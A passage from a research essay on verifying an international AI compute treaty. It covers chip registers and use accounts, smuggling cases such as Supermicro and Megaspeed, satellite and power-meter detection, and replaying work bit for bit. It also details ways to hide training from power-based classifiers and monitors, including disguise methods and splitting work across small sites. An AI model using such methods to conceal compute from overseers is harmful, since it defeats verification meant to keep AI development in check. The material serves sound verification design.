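A limit on training might need less detailed accounts if the verifier could make some clusters unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the rest of the data centre. Such a group can run models for users efficiently, but it cannot usefully join a larger training run, which needs far more traffic between groups. The verifier would still have to inspect the cables, and advances in distributed training could weaken the restriction. Developers also increasingly train models on the output of existing ones, so work that looks like ordinary use may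 be producing training data for a new model.

Under a full halt, verified idle time should fill the entire right side of the balance. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats powering off chips, with inspectors from rival states to confirm it, as a last resort for when states do not trust the monitoring of chip use, because a shutdown gives up the economic benefits of running existing models. Scher and colleagues see permission to keep using chips under supervision as a reason for countries to join their treaty, but supervising that use requires a flow ledger.

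### Cost

Precise accounts of use may require a sensor or network tap for every chip. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so monitoring every chip would take millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but would allow a larger margin of error. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as dangerous AI requires less computing power, since more parties could then break the agreement.

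Keeping both ledgers should cost less than running two separate systems, because the same cameras, seals and visits can protect both the chips and the sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that physical inspection cannot provide continuous monitoring. Sensors could fill the gaps between visits. Harack and colleagues expect intensive work from inspectors only at the start, with later visits for hardware changes, random checks and short-notice inspections.

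The weakest-check rule also implies that a limited budget should go to the weaker ledger. Once the chip count is reliable, more inspectors add little until the use accounts improve. In the early years, however, the parties may be unable to buy a good flow ledger at any price, because the technology isn't finished. They could then keep a chip register, rely on staff reports for evidence of use, and accept that a large skim might succeed.

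### Intrusion

With both ledgers, a verifier would know where a country's chips are and what they are used for. A rival that obtained this information could identify the most valuable sites. The verifier could limit the risk by comparing only site totals and requesting chip-by-chip records when the totals disagree, but it would then need more inspections than if it had the individual records from the start.

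Counting chips is intrusive too, so leaving out the flow ledger would not remove the objection. Avellar rates live video tours of data centres and surprise requests to send a chip back for examination as relatively invasive. Some sensors are less intrusive. According to Harack and colleagues, a verifier could use cameras, radar and acoustic detectors to notice tampering without learning what the chips compute.

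More detailed power readings can expose more confidential information. Harack and colleagues consider a data centre's aggregate consumption fairly harmless to disclose, but warn that a spy could extract data from readings of a single chip taken 1,000 times a second. Finer readings also make hidden work easier to recognise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip almost 200,000 times a second and detected all 188 scored episodes of training that the experiment had hidden among ordinary use. A party that accepted such a sensor would want its readings to go only to a trusted cluster.

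### False alarms

Two ledgers also produce more false alarms than one. If each ledger has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, an honest party has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with one ledger and a 71% chance with both.

Stricter limits cause more false alarms unless the measurements also improve. Suppose L is the smallest loss the flow ledger can detect with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the verifier lowers the limit from L to L/2 but uses the same instruments, it can keep the 95% chance of detection only by investigating every positive discrepancy, however small. An honest party would then set off the alarm half the time.

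Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, during an idle period. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. The verifier could not investigate each one and would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large secret job should cause. The recordings of permitted work that the monitor compares against should also include idle time. When they didn't, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was really idle.

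Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help honest parties with inefficient software reach the efficiency it assumes, so that they don't set off false alarms. The verifier may be able to dismiss other alarms by comparing the two ledgers. If a serial number in the register is wrong but the server's power and work records continue as before, the likely cause is a clerical error. But if a server's chips are supposedly switched off and have also stopped responding to location checks, an inspector should check in person whether they are still there.

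Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from all parties, modeled on those in earlier arms control agreements, to address unclear findings promptly. If the commission's questions and a focused investigation do not settle the matter, the verifier could ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty for an unresolved finding. This would keep a party from building up a serious violation through several losses that are each too ambiguous to punish in full.

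## How many chips could go missing unnoticed

Under the weakest-check rule, a verifier should spend its money on the weaker ledger. Which ledger is weaker depends partly on how many chips a party could remove before anybody noticed. The stock ledger matters most if large batches can disappear unnoticed; otherwise, the flow ledger does. There has not yet been a compute treaty, so the main evidence comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have kept getting them there.

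### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

In the interview about CSET's study of tracking methods, Tavenner writes that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and attributes the figure only to "one estimate". The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Its median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI's median in that unit is about 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. This is higher than its chip count because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100.

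Epoch AI's researchers made two estimates. For the first, they listed the public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 157,000 chips. They reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, they used journalists' reports on dealers who sell banned chips inside China. They multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

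The two results agree partly because both ranges are so wide. For 2024 the researchers allowed for 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They also guessed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips come to light, with a median of 25%. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced that guess. The 157,000 chips on the list would imply a total of about 196,000 diverted chips if 80% had come to light, and almost 1.6 million if only 10% had.

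Other estimates add little independent support. CNAS earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though possibly as few as 10,000 or as many as several hundred thousand. Epoch AI took its dealer method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum. Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET study, told Tavenner that they do. Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than its list, but doesn't treat the list as a minimum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, supply about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, so the total depends heavily on what happened in them.

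### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the men allegedly arranged the sale of some $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, starting in about 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips. More than $510 million worth of these servers, sold between late April and mid-May 2025, allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the men deceived it.

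The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the final user, and false leases made it appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it bought. Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, but the defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to replicas.

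The public charges came about ten months after the spring 2025 sales and about two years after the scheme began. If the $510 million batch contained the same mix of chips as the rest, it was equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. Running together at 40% utilisation, they would have reached the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a day.

Moving stickers would not fool inspectors who checked each chip's cryptographic key. Even without an inspection, the size of the orders gave reason to ask where the servers were going. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) uses press reports to identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

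### Fifty thousand chips in dispute

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but Grunewald reports that two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

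A gap of 37% is easy to notice. An inspector with a complete list of serial numbers who asked to see seven chips at random would have had a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. It was harder to find out what the gap meant. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes. A year after the audit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) criticized the hearings for still not establishing how many chips had gone to China.

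Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not stop the company from getting chips either. Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed in June 2025 because it resisted inspections of some units, but Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the chips came from other Nvidia customers, possibly including the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. Sellers have little power over resale, which the draft treaty addresses by requiring inspectors to approve every transfer.

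The number of missing chips may also be much larger. Grunewald cites a press report that a senior Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. Nobody has established how many of these chips Megaspeed itself bought. If the report is right, this one network moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

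### What customs officers and trade records find

Border seizures have been far smaller than the Supermicro case. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers worth over $12 million in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, in transit between two Asian countries (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*). At eight chips per server, that would be 240 chips, and it would take more than 300 such seizures to equal the Supermicro case. A larger case followed in November, when a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

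Missing chips are sometimes found later. A rack built to hold 72 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). Gigabyte could trace the rack to its first delivery but apparently no further, and a chain of custody is meant to record where hardware goes after that.

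Open records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

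Trade totals can reveal more than individual shipments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap is like the material unaccounted for in a nuclear material balance. The comparison doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices can value or classify the same goods differently, and it can't identify individual chips. It also came late, as Epoch AI published it in September 2026.

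### Nvidia's tracking programme

Nvidia has begun to track its chips after the sale with a system called Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now have to register with the system to become official Nvidia cloud partners. Such a rule would probably have applied to Megaspeed, which became a partner in November 2023, four days after it changed hands and before it had any customers.

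The programme is still much weaker than a register. It applies to companies that want partner status, and a smuggler can buy through a reseller without that status. Like other remote checks, it will probably reveal little about servers in boxes, and Nvidia says some of Megaspeed's chips were in boxes. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is supposed to watch. According to Grunewald, Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. At the December hearing, he said he believed it was happening (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. He describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling but gives no figures for how many chips it covers or has found.

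### Chips without a known owner

Smuggling studies count chips that people have diverted. Another way to estimate how many could be hidden is to subtract the chips with a known owner from the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, which traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, the dataset attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

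The figure of one million is a judgement about what further research would find, not a count. The total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue. An error of 5% in 20.2 million would amount to about a million chips. It is also unclear whether the total is in chips or H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents, which would correspond to fewer actual chips. ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

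A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Megaspeed's ownership of its 136,000 chips was on record, but Nvidia couldn't find 50,000 of them at first. There could therefore be more chips at hidden sites than chips without a known owner.

This uncertainty matters most when a treaty takes effect, because inspectors have to start from the parties' own declarations of existing chips. A party that left out 100,000 chips would be hiding about half a per cent of the world's stock, and no estimate of ownership is nearly accurate enough to reveal that.

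### Finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how visible the power use and cooling would be for hidden sites of three sizes. The table adds the time each site would need to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 3 days |
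| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to conceal them. This rests largely on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail. The true miss rate for large sites could also be above zero. If the sample had 30 of them, for example, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies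 may be able to find smaller sites.

The threshold also measures power rather than computing capacity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site under 10 MW can hold more H100-equivalents each year.

Electricity records have the same problem. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 100-chip site.

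All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger would be hard to hide. An owner could also split its chips among several sites. The servers in the Supermicro case would have been conspicuous in one 100 MW building, but might not have been in a dozen less efficient sites of 8 or 9 MW each.

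### Smugglers and states

Smuggling figures may make chips look easier to lose than they would be under a treaty. The companies in these cases had no complete register, no seals, and no inspectors with a right to enter every warehouse. Staff at Supermicro and Nvidia noticed that something was wrong but lacked the authority to resolve the matter. Under the draft treaty, a party that refused an inspection or could not produce its chips would be in breach, and the verifier would not have to wait for a criminal investigation.

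In other ways smuggling is easier to uncover than a state's violation would be. Smugglers had to deceive American companies and officials, but once the chips were in China they had much less to hide, because selling them there is legal. Dealers advertise them, universities buy them through recorded contracts, and Chinese customs apparently records the servers as imports. Most of the estimates rely on traces like these. A state cheating on a treaty could keep its purchases secret, falsify its customs statistics, and refuse surveillance flights over its territory. It would also control the utilities that supply the electricity records, and its replicas would probably be better than the smugglers'.

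Export controls and treaties also have different purposes. Smugglers supply many buyers, and a few hundred chips at each of a thousand sites would be a serious failure of export controls. A treaty verifier worries more about chips that work together on one large job, which need buildings that are easier to spot. The record therefore shows only that tens of thousands of chips can leave a commercial supply chain and that their absence can stay undetected or unexplained for a year or more. That is a strong case for a stock ledger where none exists, but we can't infer from it how many chips could go missing despite a good one.

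### A blind inventory trial

A trial could directly measure how many chips can go missing unnoticed. An independent inspectorate would inspect a fleet of, say, 100,000 registered chips. A separate team would remove zero, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 of them without telling the inspectors how many. The team would copy methods used in real cases, such as replicas with genuine stickers, false leases, and missing chips listed as scrap or in transit. The organisers would record how often the inspectors noticed missing chips, how long they took, and how often they raised false alarms.

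One success would prove little, but if the inspectors found the loss in all of 20 separate runs, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was at least 86%. The speed of detection would matter as much as the rate. If inspectors reliably noticed a loss of 1,000 chips within a couple of weeks, before those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit, a cheat would do better to skim chip-hours, and the next investment should go to the flow ledger. It should go to the stock ledger if 5,000 chips could stay missing for months. The team could also test the 10 MW threshold against deliberate concealment by running clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips in unmarked buildings and asking satellite analysts to find them.

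The closest thing to such a trial so far is at Megaspeed. In November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A thorough census could settle whether the 50,000 chips are there, but it could not measure how well the counters detect cheating, because nobody knows the true count in advance and the company under suspicion chose the firm.

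Even a well-run trial inside one company would test inspectors against a clever team that has fewer ways to hide chips than a government with its own customs service and secret police. Two governments could run a more realistic trial by taking turns hiding chips from each other's inspectors, but each would have a reason to hold back its best methods in case it ever wanted to use them.

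## How small a share of running time could be detected

A flow ledger is only useful if the verifier can measure running time precisely enough to notice when a small share is diverted. The training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, gives a sense of the precision needed. With 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a secret run at that limit would use about 700,000 of the 24 million chip-hours in ten days, or about 3%.

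Researchers published several relevant experiments in 2026. Some came close to that precision, but almost all used one to eight chips, and the only result for a whole data centre comes from a simulation.

### Where the errors come from

Utilisation is probably the largest source of error. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches around 50% utilisation. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100s and released in 2024. In the ten-day example, a five-point range could hide four secret runs at the treaty's limit.

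Utilisation varies even more during inference. A model reads a request quickly because it processes many words at once, with the chip's arithmetic speed as the limit. It writes the answer one piece at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In 2022 Google reported 76% utilisation for its PaLM model when reading large batches of requests, but utilisation during writing is usually much lower.

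Even a program that only multiplies large blocks of numbers runs below a chip's advertised peak speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measured speeds on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, of 79% of the advertised peak with 16-bit numbers and 49% with 8-bit numbers.

Recomputed operations add a second error. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to improve them and takes about twice as many operations. If engineers save memory by recomputing the whole forward pass, a verifier who measures the chip's activity would see about a third more operations than the declared model needs. Re-executing the declared code should show how much it recomputes. Baker and colleagues also consider forbidding recomputation, but expect that to make training much less efficient.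 The problem hardly arises in inference, which normally doesn't recompute anything.

Chips also slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Faults can have a much larger effect, because every chip in a training job waits for the slowest one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that overheated chips, congested networks and overloaded processors can cut speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.

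Finally, some chip-hours are lost when jobs fail. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, most of them unexpected, and lost up to 10% of the training time. In the ten-day example, 10% would be 2.4 million chip-hours, more than three times what a secret run at the limit would need. Meter readings can show that chips stood idle after a crash. But a job that restarts from its last saved state has to repeat any work done between that save and the crash, so the chips were busy for some hours that contributed nothing to the finished model. A party therefore needs to keep records of its failed runs as well as its successful ones.

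### How much work a power meter can rule out

Electricity use is an imprecise measure of computing. In Kimpson and colleagues' A100 measurements, the energy needed per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly because 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit. A verifier could check which number format the declared work used, but even with 16-bit numbers only, the energy ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the data. The same amount of electricity could therefore power twice as many operations.

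An idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its state and recent activity. For 100,000 chips over ten days, that 33-watt difference adds up to 0.8 gigawatt-hours, enough for almost 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at a trillionth of a joule each.

Kimpson and colleagues used these ranges to calculate how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out, as a share of the operations the chip could perform at its published 16-bit peak. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. The last two columns of the table convert their results into running time and apply them to a fleet of 100,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

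| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to the one above) | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of peak capacity | Running time for that work at full 8-bit speed | Hidden operations in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% | 58% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Energy needed by the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% | 17% | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
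| Hidden work needs as much energy per operation as a real language model | 7.1% | 4% | 6.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The chip never cools to its lowest idle power | 5.9% | 3% | 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Even the last row leaves room for five times the draft treaty's limit. The table's figures are worst cases. They assume that the cheat gets every advantage at once and runs the hidden work at the chip's full published speed. To test how much a cheat could hide in practice, the researchers ran pairs of jobs with the same total energy use, one honest and one containing hidden work. The dishonest jobs hid between 19% and 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest job might. With only a power meter and a checked number format, the most a cheat could hide on this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%.

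The lower rows depend on information that verifiers cannot yet get. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe a chip's clock speed independently. Without one, re-execution still leaves about 100% of capacity unaccounted for. The third row also depends on an assumption about what a cheat would want to run. The researchers read the chip's own energy counter, but a real verifier would need an outside meter, which would also pick up losses in the power supply and perhaps the cooling.

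The figures for a fleet are only an extrapolation from one type of chip. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for many chips at once, because a party could choose how to divide its declared work among them. Still, if total electricity use reveals so little about a single A100, it is unlikely to be enough on its own to balance a flow ledger.

### Recognising training on a single chip

The pattern of a chip's power use reveals more about its workload than the total does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Each update to the model produces a recognisable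 pattern in the current.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, its classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and mistook 3.1% of other work for training. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but they come from the party's own chips, so the verifier would need hardware that prevents the party from falsifying them.

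Both teams also tried to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings using four methods of disguise. They trained the classifier on three methods at a time and tested it on the fourth. It recognised at least 99% of the training for three of the methods. The hardest method to detect mixes small amounts of training into ordinary use, and there the classifier recognised only 48–88% of the training, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the trace of each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower, so a cheat would need more chip-hours for the same result.

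Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved their classifier and their disguises over five rounds, ending with 20 families of disguise. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest families, some of which they designed by studying the classifier's weaknesses.

Kimpson got better results with a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained hidden training. But the experiment did not test disguises that adapt to the monitor, or the kind that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. It also used a single small model with 168 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while frontier models have thousands of times as many.

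In a flow ledger, an honest party has to explain any hours of permitted work that a classifier wrongly flags, and nobody asks about the hours of hidden training that it misses. The table applies the error rates for permitted work to the fleet's 24 million chip-hours.

| Experiment | Chips | Errors with no disguise | Hidden training missed with the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 3% of recordings misclassified (720,000 chip-hours) | 12–52%, or at most 2% with the extra rule |
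| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types, up to eight chips at once | 3.1% of other work flagged (730,000 chip-hours) | 13–57% |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 0.6% of answer-writing flagged (140,000 chip-hours) | At most 0.1% |

These errors would not necessarily conceal a large diversion. Suppose a party spends 5% of its hours on training, using the disguise that works best against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The classifier would detect 43% of that training and would flag about 5.1% of all the party's hours, compared with 3.1% for an honest party. Across 100,000 chips, the verifier would easily notice that increase if the false-alarm rate stayed constant.

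The rate may not be constant, though. Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new H200 recordings. The one trained to resist disguises classified every period of prompt processing as training. The other misclassified only 2.4% of those periods but completely missed one of the three hidden training runs that shared the chip with permitted work. The new recordings differed from the classifiers' training data in sampling rate and filtering, so this was a harsh test, but a verifier would often face such differences.

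Kimpson's monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work. In a side test, a monitor that had learned from a few minutes of recordings from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If the party runs forbidden training while the verifier is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly check that the monitor still detects known examples of training.

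The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two could stop having distinct signatures, and that models can gain capability by using more compute during inference. A classifier that correctly labelled every hour as inference might then miss work that a treaty's parties would want to limit.

### From one chip to a data centre

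Little of this research extends beyond a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari ran training on machines with up to eight data-centre chips and detected at least 99.6% of it. Training on several chips may be easier to recognise than training on one, because the chips regularly have to stop calculating and exchange results. But eight chips are a tiny fraction of a cluster that runs thousands of jobs for different customers.

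Kimpson and colleagues studied what a verifier could learn from a single power meter for an entire data centre. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the readings. Large-scale training repeats a cycle about once a second, and their software tracks this rhythm in the facility's power use even as it drifts. Given five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without such a run. At that rate, an honest operator would face about three false alarms a day.

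The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding training from the software in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to get equally good results.

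The simulated facility devoted 90% of its peak power to one job, which was either training or inference. In both cases, several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the other 10%, so the software had to treat them as normal background. A secret job on 5% of the chips would be no bigger than that background. The simulation suggests that a party could not easily use a whole data centre for secret training, but it doesn't show that a verifier could notice a secret job on 5% of the chips.

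There is even less evidence on monitoring network traffic. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on how accurately a network tap could distinguish declared from undeclared work in an AI cluster, so the share of hours that taps would leave unexplained is unknown.

### Replaying work exactly

Re-execution would be a stricter test of declared work if the repeated result had to match to the last bit, because the verifier could then treat any difference as a failure. But rounding can vary with the order of the additions, so even correctly repeated work may give a slightly different result.

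Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference runs usually gave identical results, even on different chips of the same type, when the software, model, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in an order that can vary.

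The verifier does not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It made no errors in one comparison, which covered 71 million intermediate values from a small language model. Another option is software that gives the same result on every chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), custom routines gave identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test multiplications, while a method based on Nvidia's standard library did not in any of them.

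Replay can detect a very small share of false records from a random sample. If 0.1% of a party's records are false, replaying 3,200 records chosen at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic for such checks would take between three and a few hundred ordinary processors, depending on the number and length of the checks, and perhaps ten times as many once the work of imitating the chips is included. If false records represent as much computing as true ones, a 0.1% share amounts to 24,000 of the fleet's chip-hours, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is far below the draft treaty's limit.

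This figure covers only records that the party submitted, although replay can sometimes hint at undeclared work. Processing extra requests alongside the declared ones often changes the rounding, so the replayed results may not match the recorded ones if the party misreports how many requests it ran together. In some of Cankaya's tests, however, different numbers of requests gave identical results.

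Critics of Cankaya's working paper on verification argue that exact replay would burden every workload, including legitimate ones. A single unpredictable component in the software, the connections between chips or the data pipeline would make replay fail, and any software update might introduce one. Operators would have to freeze their systems or keep testing them, which might lead them to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

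For inference, the experiments favour Cankaya, who used unmodified software, and one of the critics has conceded the point. Enforcing repeatability in every situation can slow the chips down, but estimates of the slowdown differ. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% for one set of custom routines, while *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its routines keep 95–98% of the standard speed on chips of the H100's generation. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines it built for its V4 models. Some loss of speed might be acceptable in a treaty, but 20% of the fleet's capacity would be 4.8 million chip-hours every ten days.

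The critics have a stronger case on training. Cankaya did not test training, and acknowledges that the backward pass and the exchange of results between chips can introduce more operations whose order varies. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek prefers them because they make training more stable. A verifier can spot-check training by starting from a saved state, but the party would have to save states often enough to keep each check short. One critic therefore overstates the problem in objecting that quick spot checks are impossible because each step depends on all the previous ones. Neither side has pointed to a test in which someone exactly replayed part of a frontier-scale training run on another cluster. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

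### First tests of memory wiping

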